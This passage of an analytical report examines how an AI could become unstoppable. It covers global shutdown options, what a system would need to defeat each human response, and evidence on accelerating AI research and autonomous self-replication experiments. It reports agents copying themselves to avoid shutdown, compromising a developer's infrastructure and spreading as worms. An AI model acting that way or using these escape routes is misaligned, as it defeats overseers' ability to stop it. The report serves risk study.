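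The RAND players similarly struggled with how to switch off the riskiest robots, vehicles and control systems without switching off everything. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible, and many of the machines might come from foreign manufacturers. Some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into such products, and two groups discussed the security and civil-rights problems this would raise. The players also wanted estimates of the wider economic and social effects before ordering emergency measures. A government that starts preparing those estimates only during the crisis is likely to decide late.

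### Interrupting a system that has spread

If officials know where a system is running, they can cut the power to a data centre or isolate part of a network. A system running in many countries at once is harder to stop. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) identifies three options that might have global reach and that the United States could conceivably carry out alone at short notice: nuclear electromagnetic pulses, a shutdown of the internet, and specialised AI tools to fight the rogue system. Vermeer assumed an AI that was already globally distributed, or likely to become so, and that posed an imminent and catastrophic threat.

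#### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear weapon detonated high above the Earth produces a fast electromagnetic pulse, which creates high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. The pulse's electric field peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, and a bigger bomb does not raise the peak much. At that strength, a conductor one centimetre long picks up 50,000 × 0.01 = 500 volts, which could destroy small components. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the field about tenfold, which would leave about 50 volts in the same conductor.

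One detonation can affect more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area receives less than half the maximum field. Only about 100,000 square kilometres receives more than three-quarters of it. The number of detonations needed is roughly the area to be covered divided by that figure:

- The contiguous United States covers about 8 million square kilometres, so 8,000,000 / 100,000 = 80. Vermeer gives a range of 50 to 100.
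- The world has about 150 million square kilometres of land. Covering a tenth of it would take 15,000,000 / 100,000 = 150.

The same division gives 1,500 for all the world's land. The real numbers would probably be higher, because the areas of strong field would overlap or leave gaps. The detonations would also have to be spaced out so that the atmosphere could recover between them, and nobody knows how long that takes.

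Planners would need fewer weapons if they aimed only at data centres. But they would have to know where the targets were, and Vermeer points out that authorities with that information could probably cut the power instead.

The plan depends on four assumptions. The pulses would have to damage enough equipment, which nobody can confirm without trying it. The United States would need enough suitable weapons and the means to deliver them. The attack would have to weaken the AI more than it weakened people's ability to keep fighting it. Other nuclear powers would have to hold back from retaliating against what would look like a first strike.

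The third assumption looks especially doubtful. Large computing facilities may be among the better-shielded buildings, while equipment attached to very long cables, such as those of the power grid, is the most exposed. People could lose electricity and communications while many of the AI's computers survived. Vermeer reasonably concludes that the option may not be viable.

#### Internet shutdown

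Shutting down the internet would aim to keep the AI from spreading further and its copies from coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- Authorities could disrupt routing, the system by which networks tell each other where to send traffic. That would require simultaneous control of nearly all the largest network providers, most of which are probably outside the United States.
- They could disable the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations operate its thirteen root servers, and nine of the twelve have their headquarters in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups might go on working for about a day.
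- They could physically disconnect the exchange points and undersea cables that carry most traffic. There are more than a thousand exchange points and more than 600 active or planned cables. Disabling the ten or twenty largest exchanges and certain groups of cables might disrupt most traffic, but satellites, domestic links and private networks would remain.

Each method also assumes that the AI could not find another way to communicate. Vermeer doubts this assumption most for domain names, which exist for human convenience.

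Shutting down the internet would cause severe collateral harm because finance, public safety, traffic control, military operations and industrial control all depend on it. Even a complete shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every machine it was running on, and organise that work without the internet.

#### Counter-AI

Vermeer discusses two kinds of AI tool for fighting a rogue AI. "Digital vermin", an idea from his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power the rogue AI needed. "Hunter/killer" AI would find the rogue AI and delete it. Both tools would need strong hacking abilities, which Vermeer thinks people could plausibly give them in a world that had already produced such a rogue AI. The vermin would also have to adapt quickly enough to compete with it.

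Vermeer shares Gruetzemacher's doubt that a hunter/killer could both win and stay under human control. But its makers could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI scavenged for computing power, which might be a large advantage. The collateral harm could be smaller than with the other options, but it is hard to predict. Ideally the vermin would contain a kill switch, but Vermeer notes that the rogue AI might find and use it.

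He considers AI tools the most promising of the three options, though highly speculative. He also suggests combining the options, with AI tools first, an internet shutdown next and nuclear pulses as a last resort. The AI tools would presumably need the internet to reach the machines they were meant to clean, so they would have to come before the shutdown.

#### What changes if everyone cooperates

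Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has spread around the world, but his conclusion applies to the United States acting alone and in a hurry. If humanity were unanimous, as the definition of prepotence supposes, several of his obstacles would disappear. Nobody would retaliate, the twelve root-server operators would cooperate, and network providers everywhere could turn off their equipment.

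People still wouldn't know beforehand how much equipment the pulses would destroy, an internet shutdown would still hurt people and leave the copies in place, and a hunter/killer would be no easier to control. Vermeer's paper therefore gives much stronger support to the idea that a widely distributed AI could be near-prepotent than to the idea that it could be prepotent.

### Preventing a return

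After the September incident, OpenAI could prevent a repetition by abandoning one model and closing a gap in its own network. To stop a system that has spread, people have to find every copy that could restart it. Suppose there are n copies and searchers find each one with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of finding them all is pⁿ, and the expected number missed is n(1 − p). With 10,000 copies and a 99.9 per cent chance of finding each, searchers would miss about ten on average, and their chance of finding them all would be below one in 20,000. A few missed copies matter only if they can still run and spread, so people would also have to repair the weaknesses that let the copies in.

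The incident-management proposals of 2026 are mostly about preparing for this kind of work. Gruetzemacher, for example, emphasizes security engineering and emergency reserves. OpenAI wants governments to require developers, model hosts, businesses that deploy models, and users to secure the systems they control. It argues that defenders have a brief advantage while AI can help them fix weaknesses before strong hacking abilities spread. It also lists underfunded maintenance and recovery among the problems to solve.

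Earlier, on 16 September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary procedure for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which its models misbehave, together with six reports from the previous six months. Regular disclosure would help other companies look for the same faults. But a voluntary scheme lets the developer decide what to report and when, and Australia had complained about OpenAI's judgement about timing.

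The RAND players wanted more basic preparations, namely a plan to identify, track and shut down compromised machines, along with secure communications and backup systems for critical infrastructure. They said the United States had neither thought this through nor built the capabilities for it. Vermeer likewise argues that governments that had already agreed on their roles could respond locally and quickly, without drastic global measures. He puts even more weight on preventing such a crisis, since people may have no good way of ending one.

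### What a system would need to defeat each step

A system could delay people for a long time by defeating just one of the early steps, but that alone would not make it prepotent. The steps call for different capabilities:

- To defeat noticing, its activity would have to escape the attention of the people able to respond, or have irreversible effects before they could act.
- To defeat attribution, it would have to leave governments with several plausible culprits for longer than they could afford to wait. Existing hostility between those governments would make this easier.
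- To defeat authority, it would have to operate across so many companies and countries that nobody could order a complete halt, or influence the people who give the orders. Unanimous agreement would remove the first obstacle.
- To defeat the developer's halt, it would need working copies on computers that the developer does not control.
- To defeat a wider shutdown, those copies would have to keep working and pursuing the same ends with little or no internet. They would also need electricity, and eventually repairs, from machines or people beyond the reach of those trying to stop them.
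- To defeat counter-AI, it would have to hold its ground against opponents with far more computing power.
- To defeat the clean-up, it would have to replace lost copies faster than people removed them, or have made itself so necessary that people had to switch it back on.

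## Research and engineering ability beyond the whole human effort

To defeat those steps, a system would mostly need technology that someone could invent, such as machines that maintain their own power supply or ways to break into other people's computers. An AI system that was good enough at research could start with none of this technology and invent it. Critch and Krueger call this route technological autonomy, in which a system outdoes the combined efforts of the world's best scientists, engineers and industry professionals.

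The word "combined" sets a very high bar. Even a system that beat the best person in every field might not meet it, because the world's researchers work on many thousands of problems at once, supported by laboratories and suppliers. Running many copies of the system might close some of that gap. The work must also be "novel and independent", which seems to rule out a system that does brilliant research only when people choose the problem and check the answer. Industry professionals also know how to turn a prototype into a product that factories can make by the million, a skill that AI tests hardly measure.

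An AI system could probably become unstoppable without surpassing all human research and engineering. A system that was better than everyone at computer security but poor at metallurgy might still defeat several ways of stopping it. Evidence that AI falls short of technological autonomy is therefore only modestly reassuring.

### How research ability could lead to prepotence

A technologically autonomous system might build another system that is prepotent. The builder could be an ordinary program in a data centre that its owners could easily switch off, but doing so would not help if the system it built was already running elsewhere. The order to build might come from people, such as a government that wants a weapon and does not realise it will be unable to recall it.

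Alternatively, the system might expand its own scientific and industrial activity until people could not contend with it. Critch and Krueger compare humanity's position to that of other animals, which cannot contend with human industry. People turned forests into farmland faster than the animals could adapt, so they did not have to outfight most species. Each mine and power station the system added would raise m, the least effort needed to stop it. This assumes that the industry could run without human labour.

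Limits on physical work constrain industrial expansion, which needs a great deal of construction. They would probably constrain the creation of a software successor much less, because that might need almost no construction.

### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known measure of progress towards autonomous research is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced in March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. Evaluators estimate how long a human expert takes on each task, and then fit a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures. One way to write such a curve is:

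P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here h is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is one half, and b determines how fast that chance falls as tasks get longer. The length t is human working time, and the model may finish much sooner.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. Horizons on METR's largely software tasks now double about every 3.6 months. Models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

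Twenty-seven hours is less than a working week. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take log₂(2,000/27) ≈ 6.2 more doublings, or about 22 months at the current pace. A project needing 10,000 people for a year is closer to Critch and Krueger's bar, and would take about 19.5 doublings, or nearly six years. This extrapolation deserves limited trust because it extends the trend to tasks hundreds of thousands of times longer than any METR has found models can complete at least half the time.

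The measurements themselves also have problems. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks taking thirty. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rises roughly with the logarithm of human time, which mildly supports the method at the task lengths that now matter.

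The human times are less reliable. METR (2026) disclosed in January that, of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more then in its test, it had measured human times for only 5 and estimated the rest. A pseudonymous analyst carried the uncertainty in human times through to the results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026). The trend is more reliable than the horizons themselves, since the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that large would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

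METR also gave models research tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving on tasks like these, but they are still weak at deciding what is worth finding out, which independent research requires.

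### How agents do on real research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, reports how coding agents performed on tasks from its own researchers, which are messier than a benchmark. In October, agents completed without human intervention an estimated 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25 per cent of jobs that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

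To compare these figures roughly with METR's, we can assume that tasks in the two bands typically take 2.8 and 5.7 hours. Fitting the formula above to the October figures then gives a time horizon of about 2.2 hours, a twelfth of METR's best result. By the same fit, agents would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take about 16 minutes.

The writer Ramez Naam found a similar gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He estimated that extrapolations from METR's data imply a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 per cent success for the best models in September. That was 133 times his estimate for tasks inside OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times his estimate for Google (about 9 minutes). He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a machine has to be able to mark them.

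That is probably a large part of the explanation, but the company figures may understate what agents can do. Researchers may step in to save time when the agent would eventually have succeeded, and some of the tasks may be impossible. Researchers also hand over harder work as agents improve. Still, a system that often fails at 15-minute tasks is far from replacing a research organisation, unless it can recognise its failures and try again.

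Failures are easiest to recognise in programming and mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer. A model can therefore fail many times with little consequence and keep the attempt that works. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, found that the acceleration it measured was concentrated in these two areas and warned that progress elsewhere might not have sped up as much.

### What people still do

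OpenAI's account of its own research shows that its agents do not yet work independently. In September the company said it had built an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) adds that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and people still set priorities and decided which results to pursue. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, still under human supervision. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) says that OpenAI's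 November report also called people central to AI development.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Present limits would matter less if AI research soon removed them. More capable models can do more research, which produces even more capable models. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict many years of progress compressed into months once AI agents automate AI research.

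The most detailed evidence that the loop has begun comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR's staff reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and were confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused it.

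Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes public evidence for the doubling that is weaker than the headline suggests. The main measure, an index of combined benchmark scores, has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

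Whether the loop can speed itself up depends on each link in it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides it into three:

- More capable models have to supply more research labour. Davidson thinks this link is much stronger than he used to believe. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) points the same way. In this pilot, METR randomly assigned people to one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a single task with an easily measured result.
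- More labour has to produce more effective research, even if the supply of computing power for experiments stays fixed. Davidson argues that the recent doubling rules out the strongest claims about a computing bottleneck, but a bottleneck could still appear later.
- More effective research has to produce more capable models. Davidson became slightly more optimistic about this link, because some recent progress came from new training methods that made gains easier to find.

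The total gain depends on the strength of the whole loop. Suppose each unit of improvement leads, after one trip round the loop, to k further units. The total is 1 + k + k² + …, which equals 1/(1 − k) if k is below 1. With k = 0.5, the loop doubles the original gain, and with k = 0.9, it multiplies it by ten. If k is 1 or more, improvement continues until something outside the loop stops it, but progress speeds up only if the improvements grow or each trip takes less time than the last. Nobody has measured k, and a doubled pace of progress is consistent with k being above or below 1.

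Work that AI cannot speed up will limit the whole process. If AI makes a fraction p of the work s times faster, and the rest goes at its old speed, the overall speed-up is:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If p is one half, S can never exceed 2, however large s becomes. Thomas Kwa of METR uses related reasoning to argue that a large rise in code output at Anthropic may reflect a much smaller rise in research speed, though some of his colleagues disagree. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. But according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic also redacted the details of that analysis.

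Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human team without AI. In August, the most bullish of them gave this a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029. They brought their forecast forward largely because of METR's assessment, so the uncertainty in that assessment also applies to their forecast.

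Even a superhuman AI researcher would fall short of technological autonomy, because AI research is a single field, done mostly on computers, while the definition covers all of science and engineering. The forecasters hope or fear that such a system would soon learn the other fields.

### Laboratories and factories

Outside computing, the speed of physical processes often limits research. Cells grow at their own rate, materials take time to corrode, and a trial to test whether a drug works for five years lasts at least five years. Faster thinking shortens the time between experiments but not the experiments themselves.

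Suppose a project needs 20 experiments in succession, each taking one week to plan and three weeks to run. People would finish in 80 weeks. An AI system that planned instantly would still need 60. If it also chose experiments so well that it needed only half as many, it would finish in 30. Skill at choosing experiments may therefore matter more for physical science than speed. Simulations can replace some experiments, though their results need checking against reality, and laboratories can run others in parallel if they have more equipment.

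Manufacturing has similar delays. A silicon wafer spends roughly three months in a chip factory, and a new factory takes years to build. Better software can get more out of existing chips immediately, but a system that needed many more chips would have to wait for new factories. A technologically autonomous system might design faster manufacturing processes, but it would have to use the old ones to set them up.

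These delays would most hinder an AI that became prepotent by expanding industry faster than people could respond. While it was still building that industry, people could cut its power, refuse its orders or stop its deliveries. The delays give less protection against a successor that is only software, especially one that uses machines people have already built. Even that successor would not be prepotent if people could deny it electricity and repairs.

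### Moving faster than institutions

For a near-prepotent system to become prepotent before anyone stopped it, several things would have to happen together. The research loop would have to keep accelerating without running short of computing power. Gains in AI research would have to carry over to the abilities that defeat human intervention, such as breaking into well-defended computers. The system could not depend on slow physical work unless people had already done it. Either the system or the people directing it would have to use its abilities to defeat human intervention. All this would have to happen faster than people could notice, agree on a response and act.

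The faster research moves, the less time people would have to respond. Suppose a near-prepotent system is two years of progress away from a prepotent one at the pace of 2024 and 2025. At double that pace, people would have one year. At twenty times that pace, they would have about five weeks, less than half the time OpenAI took to tell Australia about the Medicare access. Present evidence supports roughly a doubling. Nobody has observed anything close to a twentyfold acceleration, and the limits described above are reasons to doubt that one would last.

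Companies can respond quickly to problems on their own computers. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with restrictions, and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August it restricted its Astra models further because they might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2 per cent, but researchers moved computing power to other models, offsetting about 85 per cent of the fall. Restraining one system can therefore leave the overall pace of research almost unchanged.

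Outsiders learn about advances in AI much later than developers do, partly because the most capable models are often unreleased. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that the rate of progress had not changed. The acceleration becomes clear only when the internal models are included. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low. But it judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The review was published on 5 November, 113 days after the date it assessed. At double the old pace, developers would make more than seven months' worth of progress in that time.

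## Copying itself faster than people can respond

A system that multiplied faster than people could remove it might become unstoppable without inventing anything. Critch and Krueger compare it to a virus that kills a large animal as a side effect of breaking down its cells for material to build more viruses. The virus only has to overwhelm or evade the immune system, which is a single, specialised problem, so it need not be more intelligent than the animal in any ordinary sense.

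For AI, the immune system corresponds to the defences that keep unwanted programs off computers and remove those that get in. The analogy is looser for resources. Critch and Krueger had in mind AI systems that use up the Earth's physical resources as they multiply, but the experiments so far concern software that copies itself onto existing computers. Such software takes up computing time but leaves the machines intact. It also needs people to keep the electricity on, so it could not survive if it did to civilisation what the virus does to the animal.

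### The four parts of autonomous replication

Autonomous replication means that an AI system sets up working copies of itself on other computers without human help. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests for it with a benchmark called RepliBench, which AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes. The benchmark divides the task into four parts:

- The system has to obtain resources, mainly computers. It can rent them, if it has money, or take over somebody else's.
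- It has to obtain the model's weights.
- It has to start a copy, which means moving the weights to the new machine, installing the software that runs them and getting the model to answer.
- It has to keep the copy running through restarts, clean-ups and unpaid bills.

How hard it is for an AI system to get a copy of its own weights depends on who holds them. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a system built on one can easily get another copy. If the developer keeps the weights on guarded servers, stealing them may be the hardest part of self-replication. The system could instead install a public model on the new machine, but then a different and usually weaker model would spread.

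### A simple model of growth

Divide time into rounds, each as long as it takes to make one copy. In every round, each existing copy makes p new ones on average, and defenders remove a fraction q of the copies. Starting from one copy, the number after n rounds is:

N(n) = (1 + p − q)ⁿ

If p is greater than q, the copies multiply until they run out of suitable machines, and if q is greater, they die out.

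For the length of a round, we can use an experiment by the security research group Palisade Research. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, report that each copy took between 30 and 60 minutes to make. Suppose that a round lasts 50 minutes, every attempt succeeds, nobody removes anything and there are 10,000 suitable machines within reach. The number of copies then doubles every round. It reaches 8,192 after thirteen rounds and fills all the machines in the fourteenth, a little under 12 hours after the start. (It would take slightly longer in practice, because late copies would keep running into machines that other copies had already taken.)

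Defenders could end the outbreak by removing slightly more copies than the system made, but slower removal would delay the spread surprisingly little. If they removed half of the copies in every round, the ten-thousandth copy would appear after about 19 hours instead of 12. Repairing the weakness that let a copy in also reduces the number of suitable machines.

Scarce hardware limits the number of copies. With 100 suitable machines instead of 10,000, growth would stop within six hours. Scarcity also slows growth, because copies waste time on machines that cannot run them. If only one attempt in ten succeeded, reaching 10,000 copies would take more than three days, and defenders could end the outbreak by removing just over a tenth of the copies in each round of copying.

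Running the copies also costs money. Air and colleagues put the rent for one data-centre graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs large AI models, at $1 to $2 an hour. Each copy of their smaller models needs one GPU, so running 10,000 copies on rented GPUs would cost $10,000 to $20,000 an hour. If the copies pay for their own computing power, their income limits how many can run. Stealing computing power removes that limit because the owners of the machines pay the bills, but it also gives the owners a reason to look for the copies.

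### Early experiments

The first experiments mostly tested whether a model could start a copy of itself on a machine it was already allowed to use. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in China tried this with two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba. More than half of the attempts produced a working copy. In two further case studies, a model copied itself to avoid being shut down and to create a chain of replicas.

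A post on the forum LessWrong, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, accepted that the Fudan team had shown agents copying themselves onto other filesystems. It argued for distinguishing between kinds of red line and asking which systems can cross each one. That seems right, since "self-replication" can describe anything from duplicating some files to spreading across the internet.

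The Fudan researchers then tested 32 systems, of which 11 replicated themselves (*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025). The two best models succeeded in 70 per cent of trials. A model with only about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a mid-range personal computer, succeeded in 30 per cent. Success rates rose with general ability (a correlation of about 0.69). But as Air and colleagues point out, the agents had direct access to the target machine, so they didn't have to break into anything.

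RepliBench covers more of the process, but tests each part separately. Its tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By summer 2025, two models had exceeded 60 per cent. The leading models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at starting copies and keeping access to the machines.

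A system that succeeds at 60 per cent of separate tasks would succeed less often if it had to complete them in sequence. If it had an independent 60 per cent chance at each of the four parts, it would complete all four about 13 per cent of the time (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13). AISI adds that real replication would require remaining undetected throughout, and warns in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score would not guarantee success outside the test.

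*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) introduced a smaller benchmark that ranks replication from 0, copying a file within one folder, to 5, managing copies across many systems. A second scale measures persistence. Eight models attempted five tasks each, and 26 of the 40 attempts succeeded. No task went beyond level 2 on either scale, which meant copying to a neighbouring container (an isolated environment on the same computer) or scheduling a program to restart itself. The test did not include buying computing power.

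SOCK's overall score is a poor measure of danger because it rewards speed and economy. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last despite passing all five tasks, while GPT-5 scored four times as high after passing only two. The containers also had only about one gigabyte of storage by default, far too little to hold the weights of such models. The agents presumably copied only the program around the model, which would still have depended on the original provider for the model itself.

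Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative", a lower rating than they gave most of the other dangerous properties they examined. They found only two suitable studies, which supported opposite conclusions. Their review does not cover the later experiments that combined breaking into a machine with copying a model onto it.

### The Palisade experiment

Air and colleagues ran more than a thousand trials of the whole sequence. In each, an agent started on one machine with a single prompt, which told it to break into a second machine and set up a working model there. The second machine ran a web application with one deliberate security flaw. The researchers counted a trial as a success if the new copy answered requests.

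The researchers tested two groups of models. Claude and GPT could not copy themselves because Anthropic and OpenAI keep those models' weights private. The researchers instead put the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on the starting machine for Claude and GPT to install. The Qwen models installed their own weights.

| Model doing the copying | Weights it installed | Working copies / trials without a refusal | Success rate |
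| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 2 / 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 6 / 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 29 / 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 0 / 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 0 / 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 12 / 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 / 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 0 / 25 | 0% |
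| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 4 / 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 / 48 | 33% |

The best-known result, the rise from 6 to 81 per cent within a year, therefore measures Claude installing another developer's model. The highest rate for a model copying itself was 33 per cent. Air and colleagues treat the Claude and GPT results as a rough upper bound on what open-weight models will achieve as they catch up.

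Almost all of Claude's improvement came in the steps after breaking in. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 trials, but transferred the weights in only 8 and got a copy running in 2. Opus 4.6 transferred the weights in 35 of 36. Because the targets were easy enough for Opus 4 to break into every time, the experiment measured progress at installing software much better than progress at hacking.

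The rates also leave out trials in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused 46 times out of 82, so counting refusals as failures lowers its rate from 33 to 15 per cent. Excluding refusals makes sense for measuring ability, especially with open-weight models, whose owners can train them not to refuse.

The researchers tested whether copies could make more copies, using four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the first machine and did not intervene again. The model copied itself to the second machine, that copy made another on the third, and the new copy made one on the fourth. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, an average of about 54 minutes each.

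This was a single line of copies, so the doubling in the earlier illustration is an extrapolation. The number would double only if each copy kept attacking new machines after its first success. One successful chain also does not show how often chains succeed. In a separate series with Qwen3.5-122B, the first step worked in 19 per cent of trials, the second in 9 per cent and the third in 6 per cent. Multiplying these rates gives a chain of three roughly once in a thousand tries.

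### Objections to the result

Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, told the Guardian that the test environments were "like soft jelly in many cases", according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. He thought the research was valuable but expected much less alarming results in a company network with even moderate monitoring. Experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using agents to automate familiar attacks than about AI getting out of control.

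Air and colleagues acknowledge that their targets lacked the defences real systems would have, that login details were stored where real applications rarely keep them, and that the agents were told which machine to attack. They expect the main bottleneck outside the laboratory to be finding servers that have suitable GPUs and that current open-weight models can break into. They respond that other work already shows hacking ability improving, and that their main contribution concerns what happens after a break-in.

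They disagree more about detection. Copying a model leaves obvious signs, such as transfers of about 119 gigabytes for the largest Qwen model, but large transfers are routine wherever people work with AI. The agents also varied how they moved the files and set up the copies. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion.

In the growth model, if each attempt takes 50 minutes and 33 per cent succeed, each copy has to survive about two and a half hours on average for the population to grow. At a 6 per cent success rate, it has to survive about 14 hours. Either replicator would spread easily through networks whose owners took 10 days to notice. If no copies were removed, the first would reach 10,000 machines in a little over a day and the second in about five and a half days. These calculations assume an ample supply of machines as weak as Palisade's targets,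 which O'Reilly disputes.

### Newer results

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the University of Toronto, used a more varied network. The researchers built a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine, and had it use an open-weight model to devise a separate attack for each target. They released it fifteen times on an isolated network of 33 machines, for seven days each time. The network included servers, Windows computers and household-style connected devices, all with common weaknesses that the researchers had planted.

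On average, the worm spread to 20.4 machines, and its longest chain of copies was seven generations. It also read published security warnings and used them to exploit three flaws that had become public only after the model's training data ended. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so people can halt it by fixing the flaws those attacks use, but a worm that can read new warnings can add attacks as more flaws become public.

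However, the worm spread slowly. It went from one machine to about 21 in a week, doubling every 38 hours or so on average, compared with every 50 minutes in the illustration. At that pace, it would take about three weeks to reach 10,000 machines. The worm may have doubled faster at first and slowed as it ran out of targets. Many of the infected machines were also too weak to run the model and sent their questions to infected machines with GPUs, so the copies on the weaker machines could not have kept working without the others.

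*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that this study is better evidence that AI worms can adapt than that they can stay hidden, because Guan and colleagues deliberately did not try to hide theirs. It notes that ordinary measures, such as dividing up networks, isolating infected machines and fixing flaws, still block the spread. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes an agent of this kind that succeeded about 80 per cent of the time at finding weaknesses, 53 per cent at exploiting them and 88 per cent at copying itself, which gives a success rate of about 37 per cent for all three steps together. The agent had some ready-made tools for the copying step.

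In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models may be only months away from spreading across cheap connected devices such as smart ovens and unbranded television boxes. They found that models of up to 30 billion parameters can complete many of the individual steps but make mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. If small models keep improving at their usual rate, they should match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

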